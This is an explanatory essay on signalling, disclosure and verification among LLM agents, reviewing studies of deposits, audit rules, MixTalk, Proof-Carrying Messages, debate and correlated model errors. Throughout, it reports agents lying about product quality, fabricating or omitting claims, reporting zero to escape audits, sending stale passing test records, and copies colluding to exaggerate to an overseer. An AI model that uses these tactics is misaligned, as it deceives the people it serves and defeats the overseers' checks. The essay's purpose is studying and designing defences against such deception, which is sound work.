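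*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) studies a tool that narrows the gap in this way. Suppose being taken for a strong worker is worth 1, and writing a letter by hand costs a weak worker 1 per unit of quality and a strong worker 0.5. With the tool, each unit costs either worker 0.1 in usage charges, plus editing effort of 0.2 for the weak worker and 0.1 for the strong one, for totals of 0.3 and 0.2.

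Without the tool, the strong worker has to produce one unit of quality to deter the weak worker, at a cost of 0.50. With the tool, the strong worker has to produce 3.33 units, at a cost of 0.67. The employer learns the same thing in both cases, but the strong worker's cost is a third higher with the tool. Vaccari shows that AI assistance can lower total welfare for this reason even when ability remains fully visible.

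A membership fee can make the letter a less reliable signal of ability. If the tool also costs 0.4 to join, the weak worker subscribes only for letters above 0.57 units, and the strong worker only for letters above 1.33. Between those points, the weak worker uses the tool while the strong worker still writes by hand, so improving the letter by one unit costs the weak worker 0.3 and the strong worker 0.5. A slightly better letter in this range therefore doesn't indicate ability. Both workers may send the same letter if standing out would cost the strong worker more than the strong worker would gain from it.

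In Vaccari's model, workers' signals fully reveal their ability when several providers sell the same existing tool and compete on price. Competition leads the providers to charge no membership fee and set the usage price at the cost of computation. A single provider can sometimes earn more by selling to weak workers too, which leaves them indistinguishable from strong ones. Evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, also helps strong workers stand out if the trial can be long enough.

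The model assumes that strong workers keep some cost advantage even when they use the tool, which is doubtful for text that agents write without human editing. Two agents running on the same language model pay the same price per token (a word or piece of a word), whether their claims are true or false. An agent running on a weaker language model often pays less per token, so a long, polished message may be cheapest for the sender with the most reason to pretend to be strong.

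### What an agent or its owner can lose

The standards agents use to find one another give them little to judge by except text. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol let an agent list its skills but have no field for how often it succeeds. A capable agent and one that exaggerates can therefore publish the same advertisement. Mittal argues that the two could be told apart if sustaining an exaggeration cost more than it gained. This is half of Spence's condition, which also requires that the signal be worth its cost to the capable agent.

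It also matters who bears the cost of an agent's message. Usually the owner pays, and the payment doesn't itself change the agent's weights. A cost can affect what an agent writes only through its prompt, its training or the owner's decisions about how to deploy it.

A sender can back a claim with a deposit that it forfeits if the claim proves false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A high-quality product costs the seller $4 to make and sells for $8. A low-quality one costs $2 and sells for $3, or for $8 if the seller passes it off as high quality. The seller therefore earns $4 from an honest high-quality sale and $6 from passing off a low-quality product. If the seller has deposited $8 and buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, lying earns an average of $(6 − 8p), which is less than $4 once p exceeds one quarter.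 An honest seller gets the deposit back, so the cost falls on liars, as long as somebody checks.

Tying up money still costs honest senders something, as a model in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of clients' money per period, earns a 2% fee and could steal half the money. If locking up funds costs 1% per period and starting again under a new name is free, theft is the more profitable choice in that period unless the agent stakes at least about $485. Holding that stake would cost an honest agent $4.85 of its $20 fee.

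*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes that the company providing an agent register a promise and deposit a reserve before anyone uses the agent. Users who file a claim must post a bond of their own. The initial reserve has to cover only one payout, and later claims wait until there is money to pay them. A provider that deposited the minimum and misled many users at once would therefore have little at stake for each user.

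Deposits also work only if the sender knows whether its claim is true. Mittal warns that language models judge their own competence poorly and can be confidently wrong. An overconfident agent would stake money as readily as a capable one and lose it, and the receiver would learn little from its message. The agent's owner is better placed to decide whether to stake money, because the owner can test the agent before backing its claims.

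A nonrefundable fee costs honest and dishonest senders the same, so it can make a message credible only if honest senders gain more from sending it. In Lei and colleagues' market, liars gain more. A $4 fee for each claim of high quality would leave an honest seller with nothing and a liar with $2. Selling low-quality goods honestly earns $1, so only liars would keep making the claim. Burning computation to show commitment has the same weakness. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) instead suggests bonds of GPU-hours or inference credits, which agents would forfeit for breaking a contract. These work like cash deposits, but an agent that needs the credits for its own task would bear some of the loss directly, because it would have less computation left to finish the job.

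An agent's owner loses revenue if customers stay away after a lie, unless it can start again under a new name. Gatta and colleagues point out that a good reputation brings in more business, which raises both the value of staying honest and the amount an agent could steal. Public records of agents' conduct are also weak so far. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that registries under a proposed standard, ERC-8004, have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, but their reviews rarely include evidence that any transaction took place, and manipulating the scores costs very little.

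A bargaining agent can also make its claims more credible by refusing an offer. In the bread sale, a seller with a floor of $2.25 loses nothing by turning down $2.20 for good, because it can sell to the market for more. A seller with a floor of $1.32 would give up 88 cents, so walking away costs a bluffer more than an honest seller. That loss reduces the payoff the agent is prompted to pursue. Refusing in an early round is much weaker evidence, since the seller can still accept a similar bid later.

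### Do language models tell costly messages from free ones?

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this directly. The two closest studies each cover part of the question.

Lei and colleagues gave sellers a choice between free and costly claims. In each of five runs, ten sellers and ten buyers, all GPT-4o agents, traded for ten rounds at the prices given above. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's ratings but learned the true quality only after paying. In one version of the market, sellers could also attach a "truth warrant" to a claim, backed by the $8 deposit, and buyers could challenge it for $1.

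When warrants were available, deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from about 13% of sales to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. The team concludes that enforcement changed how the sellers reasoned as well as what they did. Lei and colleagues set out to replicate an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues, which had also found that warrants reduced cheating when language-model sellers faced human buyers.

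The payoffs do not explain the fall, though. Buyers had so much money that they bought every product, with or without a warrant. As Lei and colleagues acknowledge, a rational seller in this market would have skipped the warrant, lied, and kept the full $6. The sellers may have responded to the instructions, which in the warrant market included several lines about honest advertising and penalties. Other text had at least as large an effect. In another test, sellers could message one another, and the team began each run by posting news of financial pressure, such as higher fees or a loan payment due. Without warrants, there were only 7 to 10 deceptive sales per run, fewer than with warrants in the main comparison.

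The published results also don't separate listings with warrants from those without, so it is unclear whether sellers attached warrants mainly to true claims, which is what would make a warrant informative. Buyers turned nothing down, so the results don't show whether they trusted warranted claims more. Lei and colleagues describe a follow-up in which sellers also make free announcements of their plans, but only other sellers would see them.

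Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested whether buyers can infer a seller's incentives from its prices. Their GPT-5.1 agents traded expert services like those of a mechanic or doctor. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert can tell which. The major treatment costs the expert 6 and fixes either problem, while the minor one costs 2 and fixes only the small problem. A cure is worth 10 to the customer, who gets 1.6 by staying out of the market. When customers can see which treatment they receive, an expert that earns the same markup on both has no reason to choose the wrong one, so binding prices with equal markups are a kind of message about the expert's incentives.

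In one-shot markets, experts told to maximise their own payoff charged 5 and 9 on average, a markup of 3 on each treatment. No customers came, though an honest expert at those prices would have left them with an average of 3. Experts with no stated objective charged 4 and 7, and every customer went to them. Their markups of 2 and 1 gave them a reason to sell everyone the minor treatment, which would leave customers with an average of only 1. Erlei and Meub conclude that customers looked at the price levels and ignored the markups.

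The customers who stayed away may not have made a mistake, because equal markups only remove the reason to cheat, and the self-interested experts often planned to cheat anyway. Accepting prices of 4 and 7 is clearer evidence that customers missed the incentive. Spotting this incentive was also harder than recognising a deposit, because customers had to work out the markups themselves. When the rules made experts liable for solving the problem, every customer took part.

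The missing experiment would keep a claim's wording fixed and vary only its cost. For example, a seller's agent could have a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. The agent would know which it is, and would gain 1 if the buyer's agent believed the product was good. It could make the claim for free or pay for a stamp that the platform confirms, and both agents would know the stamp's prices.

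| Price of the stamp if the product is good | Price if it is bad | What the stamp should tell the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.50 | The product is good |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Nothing, because both kinds of seller face the same choice |
| 1.50 | 0.75 | Nothing favourable, because only the seller of a bad product could profit from it |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing |

A buyer's agent that applied Spence's condition would give the stamp extra weight only in the first row. One that took any expense as a sign of quality would trust it in the first three. The buyer must be free to refuse. Another version of the test should let sellers write that they had paid for the stamp without buying it, since a buyer that accepts this claim has treated a free message as a costly one. Researchers would also count how often agents with good and bad products buy the stamp. They could run the test with credits that exist only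 in the prompt, then with credits that the agent needs for a later task, to see whether a real loss changes what the agent says.

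## What changes when claims can be checked?

A sender can also make a claim credible by attaching proof. Economists study this in disclosure games, where the sender may reveal evidence or stay silent but cannot fake it. The receiver then has to decide what to infer when evidence is missing.

### Why silence can be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may understate it or say nothing, but cannot overstate it, because the buyer can count the apples later and enforce a guarantee. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Paul Milgrom published a similar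 result in the same year.

Suppose a product is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a buyer, with equal probability. The seller can prove the quality for free, and the buyer pays whatever it thinks the product is worth.

| Qualities that stay silent | What silence is worth to the buyer | Sellers who would rather disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.50 | 3 and 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | None |

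If every seller stayed silent, those with qualities 3 and 4 would gain by proving their quality. Silence would then suggest a quality of 1 or 2, so the seller with quality 2 would disclose as well. Only the seller with quality 1 has nothing to gain from proof, so the buyer can infer its quality from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman assumed a single seller that would never deal with the buyer again, so the result does not depend on competition or reputation.

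Grossman extends the reasoning to quality that nobody can verify directly, such as how well a car is built. Buyers can observe whether the car breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against that. A risk-averse buyer should treat a partial warranty much like silence, because a seller with a good car could have sold it with a full warranty. Similarly, an agent that cannot prove its competence could guarantee the result of a job.

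### When silence stays ambiguous

Unravelling stops if the seller might have no evidence, a case Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme in the later literature is that unravelling fails when receivers are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none.

Suppose sellers in the four-quality example have proof only half the time, whatever their quality. Those with proof of quality 3 or 4 disclose it. The silent group contains the sellers without proof, whose products are worth 2.50 on average, and half as many sellers who are hiding a quality of 1 or 2. The silent sellers' products are therefore worth 2.17 on average, so a seller with proof of quality 2 does better by hiding it. If sellers had proof 90% of the time, only those with quality 1 would hide it, and the average would fall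 to 1.46. Sellers with proof of quality 2 start disclosing it once more than two thirds of sellers have proof. Similarly, an agent that sends no test results may be hiding a failure or may not have run any tests.

A charge for disclosure can also keep sellers silent. If proof costs 0.60, a seller with quality 2 keeps 1.40 after proving it, less than the 1.50 it would get if it and the quality-1 seller both stayed silent. But if buyers expect the quality-2 seller to disclose, a silent seller gets only 1.00, so the quality-2 seller does better by disclosing. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the meaning of silence depends partly on what buyers expect.

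Receivers may also fail to infer bad news from silence. In an experiment with people, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*) found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average. In the four-quality example, a buyer who takes silence to mean an average product pays 2.50 for something worth 1 or 2.

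Even when evidence can't be faked, whether the receiver learns everything also depends on the receiver's options. Suppose the buyer can only accept or refuse a fixed price of 2.40. If all sellers stay silent, the product is worth 2.50 on average and the buyer accepts, so no seller gains by proving more. Agents often face choices of this kind, such as whether to approve a refund. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies how such discrete choices let a sender withhold information. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that, in a broad class of games, disclosure has equilibria that give the sender close to any payoff it could achieve by committing in advance to a rule for revealing information.

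### How often to check

Disclosure theory rules out lies by assumption, but a receiver can often afford to check only some claims. Suppose a lie gains the sender 10 if it succeeds and costs 30 if the receiver catches it. If the receiver checks a share p of claims and every check is accurate, the average gain from lying is

10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p.

This is negative once p exceeds one quarter. In general, a lie that gains G if undetected and loses L if caught stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught exceeds G/(G + L). A penalty of 90 would reduce the share of claims the receiver must check to 10%. If a check caught a lie only half the time, the receiver would have to check half of all claims to deter lying with a penalty of 30.

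The receiver must also be willing to keep checking. Suppose a check lowers its payoff by 1 and catching a false claim raises it by 20, so checking is worthwhile only if at least 5% of claims are false. If checks stopped all lying, the receiver would do better to stop checking, and senders would then gain from lying again. If the receiver can't commit to a rate of checking, then in equilibrium 5% of claims are false and the receiver checks a quarter of all claims. If it could commit to checking slightly more than a quarter, it would remove the incentive to lie.

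The way a receiver chooses which claims to check can discourage honesty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to rate from 0 to 1 how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. A checker then changed one part at a time, three times each, and measured how often the answer changed. The model lost points equal to the squared difference between its rating and that measurement.

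Concentrating checks on the parts that the model calls important gives it an incentive to report zero for everything. Suppose a part changes the answer half the time and the checker runs three trials. The trials can give 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so an honest report of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average, while reporting zero for everything avoids all checks and loses nothing. If the checks don't depend on the report, reporting zero for that part loses 0.333 points on average each time the checker tests it, so honesty is the better choice.

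A simulated agent that maximised its score reported 63% of the parts truthfully when its report determined which parts were checked, and reported zero for the rest. When the checks were independent of the report, it reported every part truthfully. Reserving 10% of the checks for parts chosen independently raised truthful reports to about 98% without increasing the total number of checks. A bonus for each part listed created another problem, because the agent then claimed that irrelevant parts had mattered.

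Zhang and colleagues tested five Qwen and DeepSeek models, which responded almost perfectly to these incentives when a table listed the expected payoff of each possible report. The models chose truthful reports much less often when the prompt only described the rule for checks. They could evidently pick the largest number in a table, which is much easier than working out that a vague report would escape scrutiny. The independent checks therefore mainly protect against models that have learned to exploit the rule, through training or greater ability.

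### Checkable and uncheckable claims in one message

Real messages usually mix claims that the receiver can check with claims that it cannot. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) presents a game called MixTalk built around this mix. The sender sees 12 or 24 attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each scored from 0 to 4. The receiver can check half of the attributes, such as a car's service record, but not the rest, such as its ride comfort. The sender chooses which attributes to mention and what to claim about them, and adds a short persuasive statement. The receiver can make two to eight checks, depending on the game, before it estimates every attribute.

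The sender scores points for some attributes when the receiver's estimate is correct, and for others its score rises with the estimate. It also loses points for each claim it makes, and loses its whole persuasion score if a conclusive check contradicts any claim. The receiver's score is its accuracy minus a deduction for its checks, with full marks for accuracy if it catches a lie. Both sides know the rules, the deductions and each other's incentives.

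The three stories, two sizes and five sets of rules make 30 environments. Each of five models played sender and receiver against every model, including itself, for 90 episodes at each size. The table shows the results with 12 attributes. Omission is the share of attributes the sender left out. Fabrication measures how far the sender's claims departed from the truth on checkable attributes, and exaggeration measures the same for uncheckable ones. All three scores give more weight to attributes that matter more to the sender.

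| Model | Payoff as sender | Omission | Fabrication | Exaggeration | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
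| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders tend to be worse receivers. Kimi was among the best senders but a poor receiver, and Gemini was the reverse. However, this pattern disappears when GPT-4.1 mini, the lowest-rated model in both roles, is included. The other four models' sender and receiver ratings, averaged over both sizes, have a correlation of −0.92. With GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation is 0.06.

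All five models were about equally accurate as receivers, so the poor receivers were not noticeably more gullible. They differed mainly in how much they spent on checks, and GPT-4.1 mini spent more on them than its accuracy earned. Lying did not bring a large advantage either. GPT-4.1 mini made no false claims, yet its payoff as a sender was only 0.06 below Kimi's. All five models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

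The penalty should have deterred most fabrication. With 12 attributes, a typical one carries about a twelfth of the weight, so persuading the receiver that a 2 is a 4 gains the sender about 0.04. If caught, Grok would have lost its whole persuasion score, which averaged about 0.68. By the spot-check formula, such a lie benefits the sender only if the chance of getting caught is below about 6%, but receivers could check two to four of the six checkable attributes. Some tools gave noisy results that could not trigger the penalty, which may explain part of the fabrication. With 24 attributes, receivers caught Kimi's fabrications more often, and Grok overtook Kimi as a sender.

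Every model omitted more in the larger games, leaving out at least half of the attributes by weight. Receivers barely lowered their estimates in response. Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini estimated the missing attributes at almost exactly their prior average. A sender may have omitted an attribute just to save the cost of the claim, and on some attributes it had no reason to hide a low score. But where the sender wanted a high estimate, receivers should have treated an omission as a sign of a lower score and reduced their estimate at least slightly.

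To improve a receiver, the team found which of the five had done best in each episode and calculated how often those winners checked each kind of claim. They added these figures and a spending limit to Grok's prompt. Grok's average payoff as a receiver rose by 0.8% with 12 attributes and 6.5% with 24. Against the sender that gave it the most trouble, its shortfall from the best receiver in each episode fell by 5% and 24%, respectively.

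The gains came mainly from making fewer or cheaper checks. The test reused the senders' original messages from the tournament, so the senders could not react to a receiver that checked less. If they knew about the change, they would have more reason to lie, by the same arithmetic.

### More verification, more omission

Mahmud and colleagues also compared MixTalk with two extremes, using Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. In the cheap-talk version, the sender could make any claim without penalty and the receiver could not check it. In the disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned.

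| | No checks | Limited checks | Full verification of what the sender mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Sharply more fabrication and exaggeration | Mixture of claims, omissions and some lies | Little fabrication, but strategic omission |
| Receiver's accuracy | Lowest | Intermediate | Highest |
| Receiver's suspicion | Highest | Intermediate | Lowest |

Verification helped the receiver even though it led the sender to hide more. Without checks, the receiver more often rejected true claims and assumed the worst about missing attributes.

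The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't establish how others would behave. The cheap-talk version also changed both the price of claims and the checks on them. Senders have reason to make more claims when claims are free, and the fabrication and exaggeration scores add up the errors in all of them, so some of the increase may come from the lower price. A version with free claims and the original checks would separate the two effects.

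Omission under full verification is the opposite of what Grossman's theory predicts, but the theory's conditions did not hold. The team describes removing the charge for claims only in the cheap-talk version, so the charge probably still applied to disclosure. The receiver may also have judged missing information too favorably, as many people did in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. One remedy is a form that requires an answer to every question and offers "no evidence" as an option, so that the receiver can't overlook a gap.

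### Reasons that a receiver can audit

Agents often attach explanations to their proposals, but an explanation is only more talk unless the receiver can check some of it. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) propose that explanations contain a fixed set of checkable claims and a short text. They tested this with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposes financial positions and a risk manager that accepts or rejects them. The trader states its intention (to hedge or to speculate), whether the risk is within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes is within bounds, and how confident it is. The risk manager audits each proposal with a set probability, and in an audit it checks between one and all four of these claims.

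The main results concern proposals that complied with the rules but came within 8% of a limit. The risk manager approved more than 96% of these proposals at every audit rate when they came with structured claims. Without any explanation, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited every proposal. With no audits, the two agents' combined payoff was 1.64 with claims and 0.24 without them. When every proposal was audited, the combined payoff was 1.54 with claims and −0.07 without them.

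These figures show the effect of providing claims in the required form more than the effect of checking them. The risk manager was instructed to reject borderline proposals without structured claims, and it approved almost all of those that had them, even when nobody audited the claims. Every borderline proposal was also compliant, so approving them all was the right policy. A harder test would include proposals slightly over the limit and a trader that tries to get those approved too. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not test ordinary written explanations, which might have conveyed the same facts.

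They attribute the low rate of bad approvals to the threat of an audit, but the payoffs don't support this. In one condition, the trader gained 2 from an approval and lost 1 if an audit caught a false claim. By their formula, ignoring the small cost of writing, lying is worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught is at least two thirds. Audits took place 30% of the time, yet only 0.4% of approved proposals broke the rules. Something other than the expected penalty must have kept the trader mostly honest, perhaps GPT-4.1's training or the wording of the prompt. When the risk manager checked a single claim per audit, it caught no false claims, and the rate of bad approvals was still only 0.6%.

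### Records that the sender cannot write

Another approach is to use evidence that the sender doesn't control. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) considers an agent that asks another to refund $120, stating that a manager approved the refund and that the tests passed. A digital signature can't settle whether the sender is honest, because it only proves who sent the message.

In Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, a service outside the agent's control logs the agent's tool calls and any human approvals. The agent attaches the relevant records to each claim, and the receiver checks them in about a millisecond. Each claim then counts as proven, unproven or failed. A result that the agent itself reported to the log can never prove a claim.

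Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which contained lies. Under the ordinary Agent2Agent protocol, which has no such evidence, the receiver accepted all 712. Under Ghosh's protocol, it accepted 10, rejected 626, and let 76 through with a warning that a claim was unproven, so the protection depends partly on the receiver heeding the warning. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, and the results assume that nobody has compromised the recording service.

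In all ten accepted lies, the evidence was genuine but out of date. The tests had passed but then failed after the code changed, and the sender attached the record of the earlier pass. The protocol can show that a result occurred, but not that it still holds or that there were no other results. A coding agent could run its tests ten times and send only the record of the one run that passed. A receiver with direct access to the log could look up the latest result or the full list of runs. If the receiver also knew that the log was complete, the sender could no longer use Dye's excuse that the evidence might not exist.

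Some claims rest on data that the sender has good reason to keep private. A zero-knowledge proof lets the sender show that a statement about the data is true, such as that a buyer's budget is at least $50, without revealing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) proposes replacing an agent's own assurances with such proofs, since a compromised agent can write false prose but cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement. The proof does not establish that the data is accurate, so if somebody entered a false budget, the seller would learn nothing about the real one from a valid proof about that figure.

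Receivers also have to respond sensibly to evidence. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) measured how much information ten models disclosed after a plain-text assurance and after a successful attestation, a technical check of the system they were dealing with. Seven models disclosed more after the attestation, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other three, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, disclosed less. An operator can avoid relying on the model's reaction by enforcing the result in ordinary code, for example by blocking any refund that lacks proof of approval.

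## What can an overseer learn from the reports of several agents?

An overseer has to judge agents' conduct partly from what they say, so it is a receiver with several senders. It might ask one coding agent whether its program works, then ask another whether the first one cut corners. Each answer is cheap talk unless the agent would be worse off for giving a false one or the overseer could detect it. The overseer can learn more from several answers than from one if the agents' interests conflict or their mistakes are unrelated. But language models' mistakes are often related, and copies of one model may also lack conflicting interests.

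### Advisers who lean the same way or opposite ways

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) added a second sender to Crawford and Sobel's game. Both senders know the state exactly. They speak in turn, everyone hears both messages, and everyone knows both biases.

If both senders want an action above the state, the more biased one adds nothing to what the overseer learns from the other. The table shows this for biases of 0.025 and 0.111.

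| Whom the receiver consults | Receiver's expected squared loss |
|---|---|
| The sender with bias 0.025 alone | 0.0083 |
| The sender with bias 0.111 alone | 0.0332 |
| Both, if neither knows about the other | 0.0081 |
| Both, in the best equilibrium that uses both messages | 0.0247 |

The receiver does better by ignoring the more biased sender. Relying on both senders roughly triples the loss, because the top boundary between intervals then has to be one that the more biased sender is willing to report. That boundary falls from 0.60 to 0.34, leaving one long, vague interval above it.

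Two senders with opposed biases can keep each other from misreporting. Suppose the first sender to speak wants an action below the state, and the second wants an action 0.12 above it. The receiver adopts the first sender's number unless the second sender's is at least 0.24 higher, in which case it adopts the second. Suppose the state is 0.50 and the first sender says 0.45. The second sender wants 0.62, so agreeing would leave it 0.17 short, while saying 0.69 would overshoot by only 0.07. It therefore says 0.69, and the receiver adopts that number instead of the 0.50 the first sender could have had by telling the truth. If the first sender says 0.50, the second would have to say at least 0.74 to change the action. That is no closer to 0.62 than 0.50 is, so the second sender agrees.

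In this equilibrium, the receiver learns every state below 1 − 2b, where b is the second sender's bias. For b = 0.12, the limit is 0.76, and the receiver's expected loss is 0.001, compared with 0.035 when it consults only that sender. At a bias of 0.30, a lone sender can convey no information, but the pair still reveals every state below 0.40. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal every state when the biases are opposed.

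The benefit disappears if both senders are what Krishna and Morgan call extremists. In this game, an extremist has a bias of at least 1/2 in either direction, so in every state it prefers the most extreme action to the right one. Two extremists reveal nothing, whether the receiver consults them separately or together.

### Debate before a judge

Debate between models is a way to create opposed senders. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge chooses between them. Both debaters are extremists because each is rewarded for winning whether or not its answer is true. If they could only make unsupported assertions, the judge should learn nothing from them, so the case for debate depends on claims that the judge can check.

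An agent defending an answer has no reason to mention an error in it, but an opponent gains by pointing the error out. A judge can often confirm an error that it would not have found alone. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) cites a human example from 1977, when the US House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act. Supporters presented evidence on health and the environment, and opponents argued almost entirely about unemployment. The House heard about both subjects, even though each side left out what the other wanted to discuss.

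The usual reply is that a judge may reward persuasion instead of truth. Suppose half of all answers are wrong and the opponent objects to every answer, citing a real error if there is one and inventing one otherwise. If the judge upholds 80% of real objections and 10% of invented ones, 89% of the answers it rejects are wrong. If debaters learn to make invented objections more convincing and the judge upholds 60% of them, the figure falls to 57%, only slightly above the 50% of all answers that are wrong. Training both debaters purely to persuade, as Cheng and You trained their sender, would make the judge uphold more objections of both kinds, and the debate would get worse if the rate for invented objections rose faster.

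A test of debate should therefore report both rates and compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy alone and after hearing only one side. The one-sided comparison matters because earlier experiments showed that language-model judges can be credulous. Debaters that run on the same model may also accept the same false claims, which neither can then expose.

### Why copies make poor cross-checks

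Battaglini (2002) proves that when a receiver, such as an overseer, has to decide more than one thing, two senders can usually reveal everything, however far their interests are from the receiver's.

For example, an overseer has to set a project's deadline and its computing budget. A planning agent wants more time than the project needs but has no stake in the budget. An engineering agent wants more computing but has no stake in the deadline. The overseer should ask the planner about computing and the engineer about time, so that neither has a reason to lie.

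The method also works if both agents want too much of both time and computing, as long as they want them in different proportions. Let t be the time needed and c the computing. If the planner's biases towards time and computing are in the ratio 2 to 1, and the engineer's are in the ratio 1 to 2, the overseer asks the planner for t + 2c and the engineer for 2t + c, then solves the two equations for t and c. With the engineer's answer fixed, the planner can gain a unit of time only by losing two units of computing. Given its preferences, any such swap leaves it worse off than telling the truth.

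Copies of one model with the same prompt have the same biases, so the two questions become one and the overseer has one equation for two unknowns. In theory even a tiny difference between the agents is enough, but then small errors in their answers cause large errors in the estimate. With ratios of 1 to 1 and 1 to 1.1, an error of 0.01 in one answer shifts the estimate of c by 0.10. Exactly opposite biases also fail, because they lie along a single line.

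An operator can give copies of a model different goals in their prompts, but the goals have to affect what the copies write. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' benchmark, the instructions hardly changed how much models revealed. Both theories also assume that everyone knows the senders' biases, but an overseer often has to guess at them. Every agent from the same developer may also share a tendency that comes from training.

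Questioning copies separately may not stop them from exaggerating. If two senders both want a higher action and answer at the same time, the receiver could adopt the lower of their two numbers. Neither can then gain by exaggerating alone, so telling the truth is an equilibrium. But Battaglini shows that this equilibrium no longer holds if senders occasionally misread the state, and that it leaves room for collusion. Copies could exaggerate together without communicating. If both add 0.12 to a state of 0.50, the lower report is still 0.62.

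People can use the two-question method, at least in a simple case. In Lai, Lim and Wang's *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2015), each of two facts had two possible values. Receivers learned more from two senders than from one, though how much depended on how closely each sender's interests matched the receiver's on each fact.

### What agreement is worth

Agents with no reason to lie can still be wrong, and a majority vote can then cancel some of their mistakes. Suppose five agents answer a yes/no question and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

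10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

If the five agents always err together, the majority is right only 70% of the time. For cases between this and full independence, suppose all five give the same answer on some share of questions for a common reason, such as the same misleading source, and err independently on the rest. The last column of the table assumes even odds before the reports arrive.

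| Share of questions with a common answer | Majority is right | A unanimous "yes" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 99% |
| 10% | 82% | 87% |
| 50% | 77% | 74% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

A small overlap hardly affects the majority's accuracy, but it greatly weakens unanimous agreement as evidence. An overseer that assumed independence would estimate a 1% risk of error when the actual risk was 13%.

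Measurements suggest that language models' errors often overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, did so 99.9% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, so choosing better models may make their remaining mistakes more alike.

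*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models had the right answer for 98.4% of questions. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right on 95% of questions.

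Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 hard science questions and found that they shared some confident errors. The sample is small, and the study treats this comparison as exploratory.

These figures show how often two models agree when both are wrong, but not how often they err on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how often both give the same wrong answer, as a share of the questions that at least one gets wrong. Suppose two models each miss ten questions, only two of which overlap, and they choose the same wrong option on both. They agree on 100% of their shared errors, but on this measure they score 2 out of 18, or 11%. Exam questions are also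 an indirect guide to reports about conduct, because agents that all gain from hiding a failure could give the same false report even if their honest mistakes were unrelated.

### When agents review one another's work

Overseers often ask one agent to approve another's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows how such approvals can become uninformative even when no agent intends to deceive. It uses a game from Shi and others (2026). In each of ten rounds, two agents each complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after it has received the other's complete work log. In the main version, a log runs to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so they should always reject.

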